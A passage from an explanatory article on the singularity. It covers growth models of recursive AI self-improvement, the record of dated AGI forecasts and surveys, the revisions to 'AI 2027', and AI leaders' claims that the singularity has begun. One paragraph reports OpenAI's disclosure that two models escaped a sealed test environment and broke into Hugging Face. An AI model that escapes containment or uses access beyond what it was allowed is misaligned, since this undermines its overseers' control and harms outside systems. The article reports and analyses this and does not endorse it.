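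The best-known evidence on β comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with results in several industries. As Thorstad reports, they found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because the industry kept increasing its spending on research. Drug companies fared worse, winning approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

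In the model, an 18-fold fall in research productivity does not rule out runaway progress. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times the research effort (just over four doublings). Each doubling of effort therefore sustained about five doublings of the product, which means that λ was about five times β. Ideas were getting harder to find, but slowly enough that a workforce growing in proportion to the number of transistors would have more than made up for it. The actual workforce did not grow that fast because adding transistors did not add researchers.

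In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from past improvements in AI algorithms that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence mixed but also finds it plausible that returns to software research are high enough for hyperbolic growth.

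Labor need not grow in proportion to technology. If it grows as A^s, the condition becomes sλ > β. With an s of 0.5, technology has to quadruple for the research workforce to double, and λ has to be more than twice β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a version of this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three numbers: the return to research (λ/β), how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without additional people or chips. If the three numbers were 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the product would be 0.86, and the feedback loop would die out even though all three effects were present. Their rough calculation puts the present loop below the threshold. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop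 would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

### How many researchers can work at once?

The model treats λ as constant, however large the workforce. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell says he thinks this is implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, its productivity won't double within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before starting on the next. Similarly, many steps in an AI training run must wait for earlier steps, and more chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which is hard if they are copies with the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics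 more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much labor research can absorb at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the ceiling. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition, λ > β, still decides the outcome. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In this model λ > β is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient, and hardly anyone has measured the ceiling.

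### Tasks that stay human

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out how automation could lead to explosive growth, and what could stop it. The main obstacle they identify is tasks that machines cannot speed up. If a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days of the work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it is only ten times faster. An AI a thousand times better at the same work would not shorten it further. If AI instead did 99 days of the work instantly, the project would be a hundred times faster.

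Growth can therefore keep accelerating only if the human share keeps shrinking. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates how fast it must shrink. He separates efficiency, the amount of research each chip can do on automated tasks, from capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all. In older models, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this absurd, so he does not let numbers make up for missing ability.

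In his model, the share of tasks left to humans is A^(−μ), and the research output of each chip grows as A^η. An explosion requires two things:

- λη > β, so that the supply of AI labor grows fast enough.
- λμ > (1 − σ)β, so that the human share shrinks fast enough.

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. If σ is close to zero, every task is essential, and automation has to advance faster for progress to run away. Gains in efficiency alone would leave a vast AI workforce waiting for a few people to do the tasks it can't, while AI that became more capable but no more efficient would have to spread the same chips over more tasks. In this model, people always do some of the tasks, so an explosion does not require AI to automate all of them. About half of Tadepalli's simulations based on recent trends ended in an explosion.

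AI may also take over the easy part of research and then get stuck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot clears the low branches quickly, and progress then depends on whether the next robot can reach higher.

### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers would need chips for experiments as well as to run on. A fixed stock of chips would probably stop the loop if every new idea needs a large test run, but it need not if labor can replace experiments, for example by choosing them better. Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One of their models implied that labor and computing power can replace each other, and the other implied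 that they cannot.

Better algorithms may also increase capability only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100.

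They expect such obstacles to produce growth spurts. If a system relies on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI learns to improve only one of them, progress may accelerate for a while. But even if that process no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. Some algorithms also have a limit to how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

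Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around two of the most obvious sources of delay, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the large amount of compute that experiments need. Better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute that training runs and experiments use, so the loop might shorten the steps that slow it down.

More spending can loosen the limit on chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy that spends part of its growing output on research, where advances in one field speed up progress in others. In this model, growth can explode even if no single feedback loop is strong enough to cause it alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do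 not change this as long as automation spreads fast enough. But building factories and power plants takes longer than rewriting software, so this route gives more warning.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discussed the paper in a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

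### Nordhaus's tests

If growth were running away across the whole economy, ordinary economic statistics should show signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests, some of which concern what people buy. Suppose the price of computing falls by half. If people buy three times as much, they spend more on it than before, and this fast-improving sector becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only 50% more, its share of spending shrinks, and slower-improving sectors such as nursing have more influence on overall growth.

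Other tests concern production. If machines can easily replace workers, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital should rise toward 100 percent. The stock of capital should also grow faster than output, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data are older than today's AI systems, but statisticians can repeat the tests every year.

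Nordhaus's tests suit some kinds of runaway progress better than others. In their review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise growth and cut labor's share of income. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve explosively at designing algorithms and proving theorems while improving slowly at most other work. The tests could then stay negative well after a software explosion had begun.

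### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad does not claim that a singularity is physically impossible. He argues that its supporters have not justified their assumptions about growth. As an example of how strong these can be, he cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He gives five reasons for doubt:

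- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy, heat and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and says that the fish get no easier to catch when machines do the fishing. He is right about that, but in a runaway the number of machines fishing also grows with every catch. Because difficulty and labor both compound, diminishing returns alone do not determine whether progress runs away. That depends on whether β is greater than λ, and in computer chips, his main example, β was much smaller than λ. Similarly, a bottleneck slows the loop only while it lasts, and Tadepalli's second condition specifies how quickly people or machines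 would have to remove it.

Many of the physical limits Thorstad describes concern chip manufacturing, so they would hold back an explosion in hardware more than one in software, which by definition uses existing chips. But software has limits too. If today's algorithms are already close to the best possible, the loop can improve them only slightly.

Thorstad argues that intelligence lags behind computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by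 ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The model depends on how much research the AI can do, however its intelligence is measured in other units. The exponent s represents this, and with the chip industry's ratio of λ to β, an s above about 0.2 would be enough for progress to run away.

However, nobody knows what s is for AI. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with AI capability, which supports Thorstad's demand for better evidence. Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers also applies to the economists. Chalmers argued from a single case, Alan Turing, that small gains in a designer's ability can lead to large gains in what the designer builds. Thorstad replied that one point on a curve does not show where the curve goes next. Estimates of λ and β also come from past research, and a runaway would soon take AI far outside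 the range in which anyone had measured them.

*Rebooting the singularity*, written with Tom Davidson in response to recent critics, argues that the hypothesis deserves to be taken more seriously than many people take it. Hyperbolic growth is less exotic than Thorstad suggests, because it follows from a standard growth model once AI supplies the research labor and λ is greater than β. But the model does not show that these conditions will hold for twenty doublings. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the middle view that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI systems quickly in ways that matter for safety.

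### How far would it run?

No real process reaches infinity. Chip speed is limited, and there is a best possible algorithm for any task, even if nobody knows it. As AI approaches such a limit, β rises or λ falls until the condition fails, so it matters how far AI progresses before then.

In the example at the start of this section, if the limit comes after three doublings, a runaway reaches it in 29 months and ordinary exponential growth in 36, a difference few people outside the laboratories would notice. If the limit comes after ten doublings, the runaway reaches it in four and a half years instead of ten. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore estimate the distance to the limits of software, as well as the returns to research and how much AI would speed up research at the moment it took over that work.

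That initial jump can matter more than whether the condition for a runaway is met. Suppose automation makes research ten times faster overnight, so that the first doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12, but β is greater than λ and each later doubling takes 120 percent as long as the last. Progress slows from the start and never runs away, but it still reaches a thousandfold improvement in 31 months, almost two years before the runaway that began at the old speed. The runaway overtakes it only at the thirteenth doubling, when AI has improved about 8,000-fold.

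## How have dated predictions fared?

Growth models give a date only after someone chooses values for their exponents, and hardly anyone has measured those values. People have nevertheless predicted dates for machine intelligence since the 1950s, using judgment or charts of computing power.

The table compares some of the best-known forecasts with what happened. Hassabis gave his date in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, a week after his "foothills" speech. The verdict on Elon Musk comes from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that scores public predictions about AI.

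| Author | Year | Event predicted | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine ("more probable than not") | Within the twentieth century | Missed |
| Ray Solomonoff | 1985 | An "infinity point", where progress in AI becomes infinitely fast on paper | Some years after machines match human researchers | Not reached |
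| Hans Moravec | 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer has the computing power of a human brain | Before 2010 | Met early, by his estimate of the brain |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | A $1,000 personal computer has the same power | By 2030 | Met early, by the same estimate |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | People create greater-than-human intelligence | Not before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes a long Turing test | By 2029 | Open |
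| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity, with machine intelligence a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 | 2045 | Open |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | About 2030, possibly 2029 | Open |

Moravec was right about the hardware. He estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of that speed in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2020 a $500 games console could match it. Neither machine could do a person's job. Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold, but the main thing missing was software.

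Vinge chose fixed years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "within thirty years" for thirty years. But the abstract of Vinge's paper also says that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has the most exact terms, because he bet on it against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who wagered that no machine would pass the Turing test by then. Under their rules, three judges each question the computer and three humans, spending two hours with each one. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes, so the result would not settle the bet.

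Hassabis's "foothills" remark does not belong in the table because it gives a date but no event to check. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he said that ten years from now people will realize they were standing in the foothills.

### Always twenty years away

A few famous forecasts may not be representative. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a larger set in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They found 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI among 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950. They reduced each of the 95 to a single central date and calculated how many years after the prediction that date fell.

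More than a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern as those still open in 2012. This range is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest an audience but too far off for the forecast to be tested soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no support for it.

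Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' dates looked like everyone else's, came from a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reported that the pair had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had arrived at a prediction. The pair agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by profession, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The mistake did not affect the finding that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead.

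Hassabis's predicted date is about four years away, so it does not fit the old pattern. He will probably still be in his job when that date arrives.

### What researchers say when asked

People who publish forecasts usually think they have something striking to say. Surveys also reach experts who don't publish forecasts, although researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to reply. Four groups of experts polled in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of roughly 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

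AI Impacts has since run a series of larger surveys with nearly identical questions, in which researchers estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the answers of 2,778 researchers moved that date to 2047 and gave a 10 percent chance by 2027. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

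These dates may not mean much, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some of the same researchers were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect and suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast before they were asked.

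In a newer survey of more than 1,000 researchers, from December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

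The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The survey strictly defines AGI as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050. Someone who holds both views gives AGI about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

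The year 2050 was 24 years away when the panel answered, as 2047 was when AI Impacts ran its survey in 2023. Both distances fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. The distance did not shrink between the two polls, but they asked different people different questions, and the experts may have good reasons for choosing it.

### Forecasters who were too slow

Long-range predictions take decades to check. The Forecasting Research Institute has also collected forecasts that came due within a few years, and those about AI mostly erred in the other direction.

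In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. The figures below are the average probabilities they had given to the results that AI went on to achieve.

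| Result by mid-2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Outcomes with a 20 percent chance are fairly common, so one alone is weak evidence of bias in the forecasts. Four in a row, all in the same direction, suggest a bias, but less strongly than four independent outcomes would, because one general advance in AI raised all the scores.

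The pattern continued in the institute's newer panel. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had earlier found that experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040.

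People who follow AI for a living also underestimated its progress. Todd, who writes about AGI, had given a 7 percent chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That forecast was bolder than most, but the score reached 94 percent in September. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a mid-January forecast that already looked too cautious by early March. Cotra had expected AI to complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time by the end of 2026, up from five-hour tasks, and a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement was imprecise, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

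Some forecasts, however, have been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants in one survey expected slightly higher benchmark scores that year than AI achieved, except on a cybersecurity test. Musk was far too early. Todd concludes that the heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. What they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Even Naam, who doubts that AI progress will become runaway, grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and adds that he may be doing the same.

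### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The most closely watched forecast of recent years is "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. Kokotajlo described the authors as "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality".

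AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the project began but 2028 by the time the group published the scenario. *AI 2027* described the course of events the group thought most likely, and a forecaster who sees many ways for that course to run late and few for it to run early will have a later median. His median then moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026, because progress was slower than the scenario described.

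Then the predicted dates moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group added newly tested models to its data. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, up from about 65 percent when the group first graded its 2025 predictions.

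The largest shift in forecasts came on November 10, 2026, days after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

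Their new date deserves less confidence than the number of methods behind it suggests. Most of their simple extrapolations land between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several use Anthropic's own reports of how much AI helps its staff, and METR's estimate influenced the group most. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The group's own model had put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers at less than 4 percent, and the group has not worked out why the model failed. After they adjusted the model to match the new figure, it gave February 2027.

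The forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. If governments or companies did so, and no superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2027, that would not show the forecast was wrong.

### Abilities and consequences

The section of "AI 2027" on early 2026, about automated coding, held up well. Its section on the middle of the year predicted that China would merge its AI companies' work into a national effort, but its authors see no sign of that. They say their biggest error was to expect AI to become a leading public concern faster than it has, at least in the poll they had chosen as a measure. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a wider forecasting exercise also overestimated public attention to AI, though they were about right on benchmarks.

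Predictions about work have a similar record. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and hire them. Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code that year. AI Forecast Ledger scores all three predictions as misses. It had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and the only hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which was about ability. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its score is a poor guide to forecasters in general. An older Open Philanthropy review of predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus found a milder gap between ability and economic effects. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and slightly overestimated economic indicators, though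 the second error was small enough to be chance.

A forecaster can correctly predict when software will gain an ability and still be wrong by many years about when the consequences will follow. A radiologist's job, for example, depends on more than whether software can read a scan. Regulators have to approve the software, insurers have to cover its mistakes, and someone still has to talk to the surgeon.

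Some social predictions have been too conservative. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most of Todd's fellow panelists expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Sales and use can run ahead of forecasts while jobs and institutions lag behind them, because people can buy a subscription in a minute but need years to reorganize a hospital. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

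### What a missed date can show

Simon and Allen Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1990, a critic could have cited three decades of failed promises about chess as a reason to doubt that a computer would ever beat the world champion, but one did so seven years later.

Until someone builds a machine that matches people at everything, every forecast of one will be wrong once its date passes. The list of failed forecasts would look the same today whether AGI were coming in 2028 or 2128, so its length is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. It is better evidence about forecasters, since Simon, Good and Musk all knew a great deal about the technology of their day, and that knowledge did not enable them to predict when future advances would come. But if a person's dates carry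 no information, their forecast of AGI in 2030 should not make its arrival that year seem more or less likely.

The recent underestimates also do not show that today's early dates are right. They concern tests with known answers, software tasks and mathematics, where a computer can often check the work. An expert who greatly underestimated AI's scores on FrontierMath could still be right that AGI is decades off, if the remaining difficulties lie in work that such tests leave out. Trends can also break, as von Foerster's population curve did after fitting nearly two thousand years of data.

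Several of the open forecasts fall due soon. Lifland and colleagues' forecast year ends in December 2027, Kurzweil's bet closes in 2029, and Vinge's window and Hassabis's main estimate both run to 2030. A miss by Lifland and colleagues would be more informative than Good's was, because they have published their model and its input measurements, so a critic could find out whether the model or the measurements were wrong.

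## Who says the singularity is near or has begun, and what do they mean?

Most of what AI company leaders said about the singularity in 2025 and 2026 describes the present, so nobody can test it just by waiting for a date to pass, as they could with a dated forecast. Whether it is true depends on what the speaker meant, and Altman, who made three of the six main claims, gave no definition with any of them.

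| Date | Speaker | Audience | Words | Definition given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Readers of his blog | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." | None |
| January 4, 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | Followers on X | "We have entered the Singularity" | A point of no return (in a podcast that week) |
| May 19, 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Google's developer conference | "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" | The era around the arrival of AGI (in later interviews) |
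| July 25, 2026 | Sam Altman | Listeners to the podcast *Relentless* | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | None |
| October 17, 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Economists, bankers and policymakers at an IMF meeting | "The singularity is here" | AI making science and technology move too fast for people to keep up easily |
| December 6, 2026 | Sam Altman | Listeners to a venture capital firm's podcast | "we are on the eve of the singularity" | None |

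Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. An exponential curve has no special point on it, so the term implies fast growth but not a threshold that society has crossed or will soon cross. Anthropic's expectations are still no more modest than its rivals'. The company says its model Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

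### Altman's event horizon and Musk's point of no return

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) followed his line about the event horizon by saying that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that so far this was "much less weird" than it should be. In his view, the process that had started was AI helping with AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Kahn (2025) discusses this phrase in *Past the event horizon?*. Of the three main meanings of the singularity, Altman's is closest to the intelligence explosion, at a very early stage.

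Vinge and Kurzweil had used the black hole to describe a limit on foresight, but Altman used its horizon to describe a point that humanity had already passed, which implies that there is no way back. In physics, a traveler who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. The image therefore suits a singularity that feels normal, but it also makes the claim hard to check, because Altman expects daily life to go on much as before, and ordinary life in 2026 is therefore not evidence against him. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break, and points out that in Altman's version people could treat each new AI ability as another sign of arrival. In a conversation published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam,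 similarly suggested that society may have entered an era of AGI without fully recognizing it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026).

To refute Altman's first claim, a critic would have to show that the claimed takeoff stalled. If AI's contribution to AI research stopped growing for several years, AI would have been a useful new tool in June 2025, but no takeoff would have begun.

In a podcast the week he posted his claim, Musk described the singularity as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, according to LaPresse (2026). Later in January, at the World Economic Forum, he predicted that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2026, *The Singularity Roadmap* (2026) reports. Taken together, his statements mean that the singularity had begun but that part of what defines it was still up to a year away.

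At the end of January Musk moved to a weaker claim in response to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. Fortune (2026) reported that he called it "Just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humanity was using less than a billionth of the Sun's power. By that measure, almost all of the singularity is still to come. In the summer he returned to the stronger wording, saying that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That is true, but Deep Blue was already superhuman at chess, and being superhuman at many things is much less than surpassing human intelligence in general.

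His Davos forecast is the easiest of all these claims to check, because its deadline is the end of December 2026. He made the same forecast for 2025 and was wrong. Someone would still have to choose the test. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who object that humans and machines are not climbing a "single ladder". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

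### Hassabis's foothills

Hassabis spoke at the end of Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, after more than two hours of product announcements. News reports shortened his sentence to say that we are in the foothills now. In the version Stevie Bonifield recorded, he predicted that when we look back at this time, "we will realize that we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". He gave a ten-year view at Stanford, which would let people judge the remark in 2036.

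Hassabis had planned the line. He told Semafor a few hours afterward that "we debated it back and forth" and that he had wanted to be authentic about his thinking on AGI. A week later he told Axios that some of his terms "were a little bit provocative" and that he had used them partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare with more urgency. He complained that his economist friends were still not taking AI seriously enough. He gave the same reason at Stanford, where the university's president, Jonathan Levin, suggested that Google's press team might not have liked the line. According to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis said society needed to hear it "because we don't have long to prepare".

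He could sincerely expect AGI within four years and also have chosen the word "singularity" because "AGI" would not have made headlines. The interviews, where he explained himself, are therefore a better guide to his forecast than a word he picked for its effect.

Hassabis told Semafor that the singularity is "the era that we're in", which would mean that we are already in it and not in its foothills. The fuller definition he gave at Stanford fits the foothills description better. There, he said the singularity is the new human era around the arrival of AGI, and the foothills are the last few years before it. This definition does not require progress to become unpredictable or machines to design their successors. He told Axios that he saw only "soft self-improvement" so far, because coding agents were making engineers much more productive but the systems were not yet improving on their own.

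His meaning is closest to accelerating change. He expects AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. Several developments, rather than a single breakthrough, led him to speak in 2026: agents had begun to do useful work, coding had begun to "work properly", AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics, and several things he had expected later were arriving together.

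The foothills metaphor implies that the steep part is still ahead, but not how far. It also implies that people can still slow down or turn back, which fits Hassabis's view that the future "is still to be written" and that the next few years will decide a great deal.

Hassabis forecast AGI in about 2030, and he has since shortened that forecast. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, as the Chinese news site The Paper reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In August he had given up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

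Hassabis has also proposed a test for AGI, which Cheng Qian describes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). The test would give an AI only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and see whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. He regards high scores on the usual benchmarks as improvements on narrow tasks, and wants evidence of original thought. If no AI can make a comparable discovery by the mid-2030s, his claim about the foothills of the singularity will have been wrong.

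### In the singularity, then on its eve

In July, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told the *Relentless* podcast that we were in the singularity, and then said, "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used to discuss the idea over lunch "in a very not-serious way". A few days before Altman's remarks, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

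The break-in made the claim sound more plausible than it was. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity, an AI would have to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also rejected the claim. He defines the singularity as the point where AI transforms civilization in ways people cannot control or predict.

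In December Altman told *The a16z Show*, the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, that the San Francisco technology crowd was right and that we were "on the eve of the singularity". He also asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026) also reports his earlier statements that humanity was past the event horizon, in June 2025, and in the singularity, in July 2026. Taken literally, the December claim contradicts the July one, since an eve comes before the event. Altman is probably using the word loosely for a period with no definite beginning.

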